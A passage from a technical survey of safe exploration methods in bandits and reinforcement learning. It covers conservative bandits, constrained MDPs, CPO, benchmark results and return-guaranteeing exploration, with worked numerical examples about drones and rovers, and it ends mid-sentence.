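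Cheng's method bounds the difference directly. In simulations with varied historical data, this cut the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the default from 88.2 to 19.4 per cent, and rechecking all past choices with the latest data cut it to 0.5 per cent. When the history contained only default rounds, the corresponding shares were 94.1, 91.8 and 12.1 per cent, so years of records from one policy may contain little information about the alternatives. The method also accepts a starting reserve, which lets the learner run a deficit from the first round, but Cheng notes that a larger reserve does not correct a wrong certificate. All the simulated rewards were weighted sums of the features, as the method assumes, so the tests do not cover certificates that are wrong because this assumption fails.

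*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies a cumulative constraint to preference learning, where the learner shows the user two items and learns which one they prefer. The conservative versions never violated the constraint in runs of 10,000 rounds, and the constraint increased regret most when α was small. The researchers had tuned the width of the error bars on separate simulated problems, choosing the width that gave the lowest regret while still meeting the constraint.

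The floor can also be a fixed amount below the baseline's earnings rather than a percentage. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, study problems in which an action combines several components, such as the roads on a route. Their algorithm's expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the losses. This guarantee requires the baseline to use every component with positive probability. Hu and colleagues prove that without such coverage, protecting the baseline this well can force a regret of order T/log T against the best action. The learner can then recombine roads the baseline uses, but it has no safe way to learn about the others.

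### Constraints on actual earnings

The constraint in *Conservative Bandits* applies to average rewards, so a run of bad luck can push a company's actual revenue below the floor while the guarantee still holds. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives. Its example is a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt. Its method, GenCB, can run any standard bandit algorithm. In each round, GenCB lets the algorithm choose an arm if the total reward would stay above the floor even if the next reward were zero. Otherwise, it plays the default arm.

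This meets the constraint with certainty if rewards are never negative and the default gives a known, constant reward. It also needs much less saving, because GenCB counts the reward already collected instead of a pessimistic estimate of each arm's mean. If the alternative gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the learner needs about 21 default rounds on average over an unlimited run.

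Du and colleagues assume that at least one alternative is better than the default. If none is, GenCB as written never stops exploring and keeps using up its accumulated savings.

### Losses that no surplus can cover

Nine default rounds bought a trial because the worst trial paid zero. If a trial could take an amount M out of the budget, the learner would have to save for

M / (αμ₀)

rounds first. At 0.05 per round, a loss of 50 takes 1,000 rounds and a loss of 50,000 takes a million. If M has no upper limit, no finite saving is enough, and a learner that follows the rule never makes the trial.

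The rule can fail when a mistake is catastrophic, even if no reward is negative. Suppose the default for the learner in the hall with two doors is to stay in the hall, which earns 0.5 per round. After nine rounds, it has saved enough to open a door. If it opens the wrong one, its total reward still meets the constraint in that round but violates it in every later round, because the learner can no longer return to the default.

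M would therefore have to include everything the default would have earned over the rest of the run. Suppose a drone has a planned life of 1,000 flights and earns nothing after a crash. With α = 0.1, the learner could risk a crash only after 900 default flights, when it had already earned 90 per cent of the default's total. This may be acceptable for a cheap drone near the end of its life, but a system with no planned end could never take the risk.

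In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the learner starts with a budget, and play stops for good once the budget reaches zero (ruin). The paper assumes that at least one arm, played forever, has a positive chance of never ruining the learner, since otherwise every policy ends in ruin. It also warns against simply replacing the length of the run with the time of ruin in an ordinary bandit algorithm, because the chance of ruin within a finite time is generally very hard to calculate.

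### Safety in every round

If one bad round cannot be undone, every round has to be safe, however much reward the learner has saved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. The learner can therefore never try an arm that might yield nothing, unless it can approach that arm gradually. If rewards are linear and never negative, and the learner can blend actions, it can safely start by mixing up to a share α of any other action into the baseline. With α = 0.1, for example, the blend is at least 90 per cent baseline, so its expected reward is at least 90 per cent of the baseline's.

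*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same constraint to several related tasks, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies it to a network of agents. In the network, only the average reward over all agents has to stay above the floor, so an action can count as safe even if it badly harms one agent.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses a separate safety limit instead of a floor on reward. The loss and the safety value both depend linearly on the same unknown vector, so the learner can use the losses it observes to work out which actions are safe. The paper's algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from a small region that is safe for every vector the designer considers possible. It then estimates the vector, finds the actions that are safe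 for every vector still compatible with the data, and plays the most promising one.

Suppose a machine has a single setting x, the strain on it is μx, the limit is 1, and the designer knows only that the slope μ is at most 10. Settings up to 0.1 are safe from the start. If trials there show that the slope is between 1.5 and 2.5, every setting up to 0.4 is safe, and the next trial can go four times as far as any before it. Safe-LUCB can make this jump because it assumes that the strain is linear, so the slope is the same at every setting. SafeOpt with L = 10 could not, because its steps depend on the steepest slope the designer allowed for. If the strain actually curves upwards beyond 0.1, the jump could break the machine, and the earlier trials might give no warning.

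The first phase is shorter when the known safe actions have more slack, meaning distance from the limit, because slack allows larger settings, which make the slope easier to estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learner uses error bars of two standard deviations, estimating the slope to within 0.5 takes 400 trials at x = 0.1 but 100 at x = 0.2. With no slack, the learner could not move away from x = 0.

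The regret also depends on how far the best safe action is from the safety limit, a distance Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, a short first phase is enough to certify the best action, and the regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, as it would be without a safety limit. If the gap is zero, the best action is right at the limit, and the learner always stays a little short of it. The regret bound is then of order T^(2/3), which also applies if the learner doesn't know the gap. Over a million rounds, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

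Amani and colleagues left open whether the slower rate was necessary. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* states that a modified version of its algorithm achieves regret of √T · log T in their setting. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, reach regret of √(d³T), up to logarithms, without violations. Their method adds random noise to its estimates, picks the action that looks best under them, and then moves it towards a known safe action. They report that it needs much less computation than earlier methods with the same regret.

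*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) applies a limit in every round, but only to the expected cost. The learner chooses probabilities for its actions, and the average cost under those probabilities must stay within the limit. If the safe action costs 0.2, the limit is 0.5 and an untested action may cost 1, the learner may play the untested action with a probability of up to 37.5 per cent. If that action destroys the machine, the rule allows a 37.5 per cent chance of losing it in a single round. Here too, the slack between the safe action's cost and the limit makes exploration possible, and the paper's algorithm can estimate this slack by repeating the safe action at the start.

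### Gaussian process bandits with a fixed first phase

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the two phases to nonlinear functions. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, first plays random actions from the seed set, then plays the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those whose lower bound on safety is at least h. It needs neither L nor a bound on the RKHS norm, because it assumes that the reward and safety functions are random draws from Gaussian processes that the designer knows. A designer with one machine can hardly check this assumption.

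SafeOpt only competes with the best setting it can reach from the seed set. SGP-UCB competes with the best action anywhere whose safety value is at least h + ε, even if unsafe actions lie in between. Its regret is at most

B·T′ + √(C·T·β·γ),

where T′ is the length of the first phase, B bounds the loss per round during that phase, C depends on the noise, and β and γ are the confidence and information terms familiar from SafeOpt. For common kernels the second term grows more slowly than T. The length T′ grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin makes the first phase about four times as long.

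The stronger result requires a much richer seed set. If the safety function is linear in d variables, d independent safe actions are enough. For the squared exponential kernel, the seed set needs on the order of (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ actions. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.01 and T = 500 rounds, that is about 160 actions for two variables and a million for five. With five variables, the designer would therefore have to know in advance much of what the learner is meant to find out.

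The experiments used 100 actions in two dimensions and 500 rounds. SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt with a large seed set, but it did poorly with a small one. A version without the first phase hardly improved, because it never expanded its safe set properly. The researchers capped the first phase at 100 rounds, although the theorem would require at least 73,000 with their settings. They acknowledge that loose constants affect the guarantees of all these algorithms and make them hard to compare.

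### From rounds to episodes

A 2021 framework by Yang and others covers reinforcement learning as well as bandits. Hu and colleagues list it among the extensions that preserve a fixed share of the baseline's total performance. In reinforcement learning, a round can be a whole episode and an arm a whole policy, so the savings have to cover everything a new policy could lose in an episode. A bad choice in the web example loses one click, but a bad policy can keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

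*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the stricter approach to reinforcement learning, requiring every episode to meet the limit in expectation. Its algorithm builds on a linear bandit and assumes that the learner starts with a strictly safe policy, one that meets the limit with some slack. It also assumes that each episode starts afresh, which is impossible if a drone was wrecked in an earlier episode.

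## Constrained Markov decision processes: limits on expected cost

A conservative learner counts harm as reward lost against a baseline policy. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart, with a separate cost, such as 1 for every step above a speed limit, and a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximize E[total reward under π] subject to E[total cost under π] ≤ d.

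A constrained Markov decision process can have several costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays or maximizing throughput. A limit on the average suits delays, because a quick delivery can make up for an earlier slow one.

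Setting a limit on expected cost spares the designer from guessing how heavily to weight the cost, which they would have to do if they subtracted it from the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle that was wider than its permitted area. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and when the penalty was 5 it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward.

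### When the whole system is known

If the designer knows all the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, describe the method for episodes of H steps. The unknowns are the numbers qₕ(s, a), each of which is the probability that the system is in state s at step h and the policy takes action a there. Together they form the policy's occupancy measure. Both expected totals are plain sums over these numbers, so the problem becomes

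maximize Σ qₕ(s, a) · rₕ(s, a)

subject to Σ qₕ(s, a) · cₕ(s, a) ≤ d,

where r is the reward, c is the cost, and the sums run over all steps, states and actions. Further equations require the probability of being in a state at step h to equal the probability of arriving there from step h − 1. No expression multiplies two unknowns, so a standard solver can find the optimum. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability qₕ(s, a) divided by the total of qₕ(s, ·) over all actions.

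Suppose a drone can take two routes. The fast route earns 10 on average and ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The slow route earns 6 and never ends in a crash. A crash has a cost of 1, and the limit d on expected cost is 0.05. If the policy takes the fast route with probability x, its expected reward is 6 + 4x and its expected cost is 0.1x. The limit allows x to be at most 0.5, so the best policy chooses each route with probability 0.5 and earns 8 on average. Always flying the fast route would break the limit, and always flying the slow one would earn only 6. Efroni and his co-authors point out that a CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one.

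The other classical method puts a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximizes

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d).

At a penalty of 40, the fast route is worth 10 − 40 × 0.1 = 6, the same as the slow one. The learner always prefers the fast route at a lower penalty and the slow route at a higher one. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that a broad class of problems has no duality gap, so the right penalty gives the same optimal value as the limit. In the example, that value is 8. The penalty alone doesn't make the learner toss a coin, though, since at 40 it is indifferent between the routes.

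### A price that rises after the damage

A learner that doesn't know the system doesn't know the right price either. Primal-dual methods adjust the price and the policy together. Achiam and colleagues give the usual rule for the price,

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α · (J(πₖ) − d)),

where J(πₖ) is the expected cost of the current policy and α is a step size. The price goes up only if the policy the learner is already using exceeds the limit.

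Let α be 20 in the two-route example, and suppose the learner is told the true crash probability of each route it flies. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0, so the learner takes the fast route, and each flight adds 20 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 1 to the multiplier. Reaching 40 takes 40 flights, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so a single drone has about a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

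The problem is worse for a real learner, which has to estimate the crash probability from its own flights. The estimate is zero until a drone crashes, so the multiplier stays at zero too. With only one drone, the multiplier cannot affect any decision before the crash it is supposed to prevent.

The designer could instead start with a high Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes cost more heavily. When Achiam and his co-authors tried an initial value of 1,000 in their simplest environments, the policies stayed within the limit, but the reward could fall substantially. A high initial value isn't reliable protection either, because the multiplier falls while the cost is low, and the learner may then discover a new and more dangerous behaviour. Under a primal-dual method, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its cost then rose sharply,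 and the multiplier didn't increase fast enough to contain it.

### The limit as an accepted risk

In the example, a crash has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so the expected total cost equals the probability of a crash. The limit d is the crash probability that the designer accepts in each episode.

With d at one in a thousand, a policy at the limit causes ten crashes on average over 10,000 episodes. To keep the chance of any crash in the whole run to 1 per cent, d would have to be one in a million. By the 3/n rule, confirming that a policy meets this limit would take about three million episodes without a crash.

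Discounting can hide the risk of a catastrophe late in an episode. In many CMDPs, including those of Achiam et al., a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as 0.049, so a policy that is certain to destroy the drone at that step satisfies a limit of 0.05. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, step 300 is six seconds into the flight. Discounting makes sense for rewards that are worth more when they come early, but a designer who wants to cap the probability of a catastrophe has to leave the cost undiscounted.

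### Limiting the change in policy

Achiam and his co-authors proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which aims to keep every policy near the cost limit during training, not just the last one. It does this by keeping each update small enough that data from the old policy can still predict the cost of the new one.

For each update, the learner collects episodes with its current policy. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. The KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. Here δ is a step size, not the failure probability of earlier sections. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, δ = 0.01 lets it shift to about 57 and 43 per cent.

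The prediction can be wrong because it relies on the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may end up in others. Proposition 2 of the paper limits the error:

J(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Suppose the learner follows the new policy for one step and then goes back to the old one. The expected future cost changes by an amount that depends on the state, and ε is the size of the largest such change. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the cost adds up over a long future, and the other because small differences in behaviour gradually carry the system to different states.

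With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 10,000, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound allows more cost than even the worst policy could incur. To guarantee an excess below 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The policy with two equally likely actions could then shift only from 50 to 50.005 per cent in one update, and would need about 1,400 updates to move as far as it moves in one with δ = 0.01.

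The numbers are even less useful for a crash that costs 1 and happens once. The cost is then at most 1, and guaranteeing an excess risk of at most one in a thousand would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The designer also doesn't know ε beforehand, because it depends on the new policy and on states the learner may never have seen.

Achiam and his co-authors derive another update that would keep every policy within the limit, provided the first policy is. This update subtracts a penalty for any change in policy, but the penalty would make the steps too small in practice, so they replace it with the fixed step size δ. They approximate the result further to make it work for neural networks with thousands of parameters. If an approximation error takes the policy over the limit and no permitted step leads back, they use the next update only to reduce cost, regardless of reward. This is a sensible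 repair if a robot has strayed outside its area, but it cannot help if the robot has been destroyed.

A learner can build in a safety factor by training a model to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and adding that chance to the cost. A near miss then raises the cost even if no harm follows, which gives the learner a warning. But the model learns from the same data as the policy, so it may not predict a kind of accident that has never happened.

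In the experiments, a point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid had to run in circles inside a narrow area, and the first two also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task, while the primal-dual method often overshot the limit or stayed too far below it. This is good evidence that small policy changes help in practice, but the bound does not guarantee such results, since it would also have allowed much worse ones. The simulated robots could also leave their area or touch a bomb as often as it took to learn.

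### Optimism about cost

Efroni and colleagues study a learner that starts without any knowledge of the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. It plays K episodes of H steps, all from the same starting state. They measure two kinds of regret, one for the reward and one for the cost. The regret in cost adds up how far each episode's policy exceeds the limit:

Σ max(0, J(πₖ) − d).

Their first algorithm, OptCMDP, applies the optimism of UCRL2 to the linear program. It is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, and replaces each unknown cost with the lower end of its confidence interval so that the learner never rules out the best policy.

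SafeOpt judges safety by the worst plausible value, whereas OptCMDP allows a policy if its lowest plausible cost is within the limit. In the two-door example, OptCMDP would therefore classify both doors as harmless until it had opened the harmful one.

With probability at least 1 − δ (again a failure probability), both regrets are at most of the order of

√(S · N · H⁴ · K),

leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. S is the number of states, and N is the number of states that can follow any one action. With S = 20, N = 5 and H = 10, this comes to a million units of excess cost over a million episodes, or 1 per episode, when no episode can cost more than 10. Over a hundred million episodes, the average excess falls to 0.1, but the total rises to ten million.

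For a problem such as battery wear, the falling average matters. For crashes, the relevant measure is the total, which the bound allows to keep growing. The bound also covers only the excess above the limit d, so the crashes that d permits in every episode are additional.

### Good episodes that pay for bad ones

Linear programs become very large for realistic systems. The one in OptCMDP has on the order of S²·A·H unknowns, where A is the number of actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion. Efroni and his colleagues therefore also analyse two algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier and need far less computation, but they can prove only a weaker guarantee for them. It limits the sum

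Σ (J(πₖ) − d),

in which an episode below the limit counts as negative and can cancel an episode above it.

This happens in the two-route example if the learner breaks the tie at a price of 40 in favour of the slow route. The price then drops to 39, so the learner prefers the fast route again, and the next flight raises the price back to 40. The learner alternates between the routes for ever. Over 10,000 flights, the sum with cancellation is about 2, all from the first 40 flights. Without cancellation it is about 251, because every second flight exceeds the limit by 0.05.

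Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the weaker measure, which lets safe episodes cancel out violations, does not capture safety for a learner that must respect its constraints while it learns. They point out that driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for having crashed a vehicle into a wall. They trace the cancellation to the optimization method, which converges only on average while the individual policies keep oscillating.

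Their algorithm damps the swings with two extra terms. One rewards the policy for choosing actions randomly, so that near a Lagrange multiplier of 40 it would mix the routes instead of jumping from one to the other. The other pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at each update. Müller and his co-authors prove that both regrets, counted without cancellation, grow at most like K^0.93. This was the first such result for a primal-dual algorithm with manageable computing time, and it means that the learner cannot keep breaking the limit by the same amount for ever.

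This rate is slow, however, as halving the average excess in the bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier that achieves a rate of √K without cancellation, but the 2024 paper describes that algorithm as lacking the desired computational efficiency.

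In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard method kept breaking the limit, while the damped method's swings died down. The researchers chose the damped method's settings by trial and error because the theorem's settings would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

Preventing low-cost episodes from cancelling out violations in others matters most when each episode affects a different person, or when the harm heals between episodes. A patient who received a dangerous dose gains nothing from the next patient's mild one. It matters much less when the cost is the probability of a crash that cannot be undone. Over 10,000 flights, a learner that alternates between the routes causes 502 crashes on average. The optimal policy, which chooses by coin toss and never exceeds the limit, causes 500, so the limit d itself allows nearly all of these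 crashes.

Müller and colleagues also explain why no algorithm can avoid violations entirely in this setting. A learner that knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. Unless the learner is given further knowledge, they can therefore guarantee approximate safety only in most episodes.

### No violations, given a safe policy

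*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that a learner can avoid all violations, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it is given a strictly safe policy (one that meets the limit with some slack) and that policy's cost. If the learner is told only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, it may violate the limit, but the total violation is bounded.

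As in bandits with a limit on expected cost, the slack determines how fast the learner can explore. Suppose the known policy crashes on 1 per cent of flights, the limit is 5 per cent, and an untested policy might always crash. If the learner draws at random which of the two to fly, it may choose the untested one with probability p as long as

p + 0.01 · (1 − p) ≤ 0.05,

which allows about one flight in 25. A hundred trials of the new policy then take about 2,500 flights, and the learner earns only the old policy's reward on the other 2,400. If the old policy crashed on 3 per cent of flights, the same hundred trials would take nearly 4,900.

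None of these flights violates the constraint, because the constraint applies to the average over the random draw. But if the untested policy does always crash, the 2,500 flights destroy about 124 drones. "Zero violation" in this literature means only that the expected cost never exceeds d, so crashes can still happen.

A designer who wants to forbid crashes entirely might set d to zero. This removes the slack that the guarantee depends on, because costs are never negative and so no policy can have an expected cost below the limit. The known safe policy would meet the limit exactly, and the learner could never mix in anything that might incur a cost. A CMDP therefore gives a learner room to explore only if the designer accepts some risk of the harm, or assigns the cost to a milder event that comes before it.

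Other methods with guarantees throughout learning rely on different assumptions. Efroni and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and Ratliff in which every policy satisfies the constraints with high probability, even though the learner starts without knowing the rewards or costs. The learner must know the transition probabilities and begin with a safe policy. The method also assumes that the system is ergodic, which excludes irreversible failures.

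*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the limit on expected cost with a condition for each state, because a limit on an average can still allow violations. This brings the problem closer to methods based on Lyapunov functions, which researchers have also used to keep CMDP learners approximately safe during training.

### What the benchmarks count

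Most of the evidence on CMDP methods with neural networks comes from simulated robots. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, a widely used set of tests in which a point, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal on a flat surface without entering unsafe areas. Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added further tasks, such as running without exceeding a speed limit.

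*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a much faster benchmark in the same tradition, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a humanoid has to move forward while crouching under a low ceiling. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the ground. The researchers trained each method ten times, for 500 million steps each time. They called a final policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, was below 25.

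| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, out of 24 | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | multiplier that reacts faster | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | shows the policy its remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | small policy changes | 20 | 6 |
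| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 14 | 3 |

Each column counts cases out of the 24 combinations of task and level. The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable at staying within the cost limit at the end of training, but it rarely earned the highest reward. P3O earned the highest reward most often but broke the limit in seven of the 24 cases.

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still be dangerous. If a wreck cost 100 and nothing else cost anything, a policy that wrecked the robot in one episode out of five would have an average cost of 20 and count as safe under any limit of 20 or higher. Even under a stricter limit, a policy could complete 128 test episodes without a wreck and still have a risk of about 2.3 per cent per episode.

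The final scores also leave out what happens during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods exceeded the cost limit of 25 on the easiest level, averaging the excess over all of training. P3O learned fastest on average and had the largest excess on every task but one. On the task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the cost limit itself. Only FOCOPS stayed within the cost limit throughout training on that task, but it barely learned the task. All four methods met the cost limit at the end, so the final scores showed no difference in safety between them.

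No violations occurred during training in two tasks, but even the method that ignores cost ended within the limit on those tasks. In two others, pushing a block and circling inside a boundary, all four methods had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the learner must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. Müller and colleagues describe the same obstacle in theory, and more training does not remove it.

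A run with an excess of zero could still be harmful, because the measure ignores all cost up to the limit. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, training takes 500,000 episodes, and a learner that stayed exactly at the limit would accumulate a total cost of 12.5 million with an excess of zero. Kim and colleagues give each problem a limit on failures. For a catastrophe that limit would be zero, so the figure to report would be the share of training runs with no failures.

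An agent can be trained to meet a stricter limit, but it earns less reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it met each of them. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. They mention nuclear reactor control as an application with no margin for error, but the strictest limit in this experiment still allowed a cost of 15 per episode.

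## Keeping a way back: exploring only where return is guaranteed

Most of the methods so far assume that somebody returns the learner to its starting point after each trial. Nobody can do that for a rover on Mars, which starts each step where the last one ended. If it drives into a steep crater, it may reach the floor undamaged and be safe there, but if it cannot climb out, it will never explore the rest of the planet. So a learner that nobody resets has to check both that the next state is safe and that it can get back from it.

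### One run instead of many

A constrained Markov decision process limits an average over many runs, but the rover has only one run. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use a delivery robot to show how much the average over many runs can differ from the result of a single long run. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and passes through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips. The detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80. But if the robot always takes the direct route, somebody will almost certainly destroy it eventually. It will earn nothing after that, so its average reward per trip tends to zero as the period gets longer.

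The review calls a reward process ergodic if the average over time in a single run equals the average over many runs. This differs from the ergodicity assumption that the learner can get from any state to any other. Usually neither holds if there is a fatal state with no exit.

In this example, the designer could avoid the mistake by adding up the expected reward over the robot's whole life. Over n trips, the direct route earns 8,910 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) points on average and the detour earns 80n, so the detour's total is higher from the 23rd trip onwards.

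In the review's other main example, even the expected total is misleading. A player starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent and tails takes away 40 per cent, so the expected total grows by 5 per cent per toss and reaches about 13,000 after 100 tosses. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with 0.52 points. The average is high only because a few players reach very large totals. A player who staked a quarter of their points on each toss would have about 186 after the same 50 heads and 50 tails.

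The review describes three ways to make a learner optimize its own long-run outcome, such as adding the typical growth rate to the objective. Researchers have tried them only on fairly simple tasks. One of them also has to record a series of returns before it can learn from them. That is harmless in a simulated coin game, but the delivery robot's record would not include the danger until somebody had destroyed the robot.

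### Return with high probability

Moldovan and Abbeel build the single run into their definition of safety. The learner follows an outbound policy until somebody recalls it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies

E[Pr(the learner gets home from its state at time T)] ≥ p.

The average accounts for both chance and the learner's remaining uncertainty about its environment. A safety level of 0.98 means a 2 per cent probability of failure.

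The definition applies to policies because the same action can belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one. Suppose a bridge holds on 95 per cent of crossings. One trip across and back succeeds with probability 0.90, and five such trips with probability 0.60. At a safety level of 0.9, a plan to make one trip is safe and a plan to make five is not.

The learner must also have a single return policy that works in every environment it considers possible. If one of two tracks leads home and the other leads over a cliff, a way home certainly exists, but a learner that does not know which is which has only an even chance of taking it.

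Averaging the possible environments into a single model is also unsafe. Suppose a rover is at the foot of a slope with home at the top, and the probability that it can climb the slope is 0.9. If the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail, so the probability of return is 0.9 however often the rover tries. In the averaged model, each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home.

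Deciding whether any policy meets a given level is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one of the three alternatives in every clause true. They turn the puzzle into a map where the learner has to pass through one of three states for each clause, and can leave a state only if its alternative is true. The learner has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

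They therefore solve a stricter problem that a computer can handle. It uses the averaged model, but adds a correction for every uncertain move:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))].

Here P(s′) is the unknown probability that action a leads from s to s′, p(s′) is its average under the learner's beliefs, and the sum runs over all s′. The correction is never positive. For a climb that is possible with probability q, it is −2q(1 − q), or −0.18 per attempt on the slope above. The estimated chance of return v then satisfies

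v = 0.9 + 0.1v − 0.18,

which gives v = 0.8. The true value is 0.9, so the method doubles the probability of failure, as Moldovan and Abbeel also found in one of their experiments. They prove that the corrected estimate never exceeds the true probability under the learner's beliefs.

The algorithm first finds the best return policy under this correction. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process that rewards visits to unknown places and requires a high enough estimated chance of return. It replans after every move and treats its current position as the new home, so the guarantee covers each plan separately but not the whole run.

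The first experiments used grids whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. The learner could go down any drop but climb only one unit at a time. In one grid, a move to the east was safe with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would have blocked the way back. At a safety level of 1, the algorithm rejected the move, although there was much more to discover in the east. At a lower safety level, it made the move. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of squares explored, because learners without it got stuck.

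Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a Martian area of 2 by 1 kilometres for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could go down many slopes that it could not climb back up. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed, in units of entropy.

| Safety level | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
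|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 level to the averaged model did just as badly. The 0.70 level accepts plans with up to a 30 per cent chance of no return, and the paper gives one result per level for one piece of terrain, so the high score at 0.70 may be partly luck.

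A level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions by a Solar-Powered Rover* (2023) explains a similar restriction. It models the rover's faults with a Poisson distribution, which puts no upper bound on their number, so a long enough series of faults can always break a fixed safety limit. The paper therefore looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a safe region.

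### A certified way in and a certified way out

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, which assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads and that only the safety value f(s) of each state is unknown. Because each action leads where the learner expects, SafeMDP can classify individual states as safe and reuse SafeOpt's certified safe set.

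A new state has to pass three tests. Each is an operator on S, the set of states already admitted:

R_safe(S) = S ∪ {s : f(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) > h for some s′ in S}

R_reach(S) = S ∪ {s : some action leads from a state in S to s}

R_ret(U, S) = S ∪ {s in U : some action leads from s to a state in S}

The first operator adds what the learner could certify if it knew f on S to within ε, as in SafeOpt. The second adds every state one step away. The third adds the states in a set U from which one step leads back to S. Repeating it until nothing changes gives R̄_ret(U, S), which includes return paths of any length through U. SafeMDP can then admit

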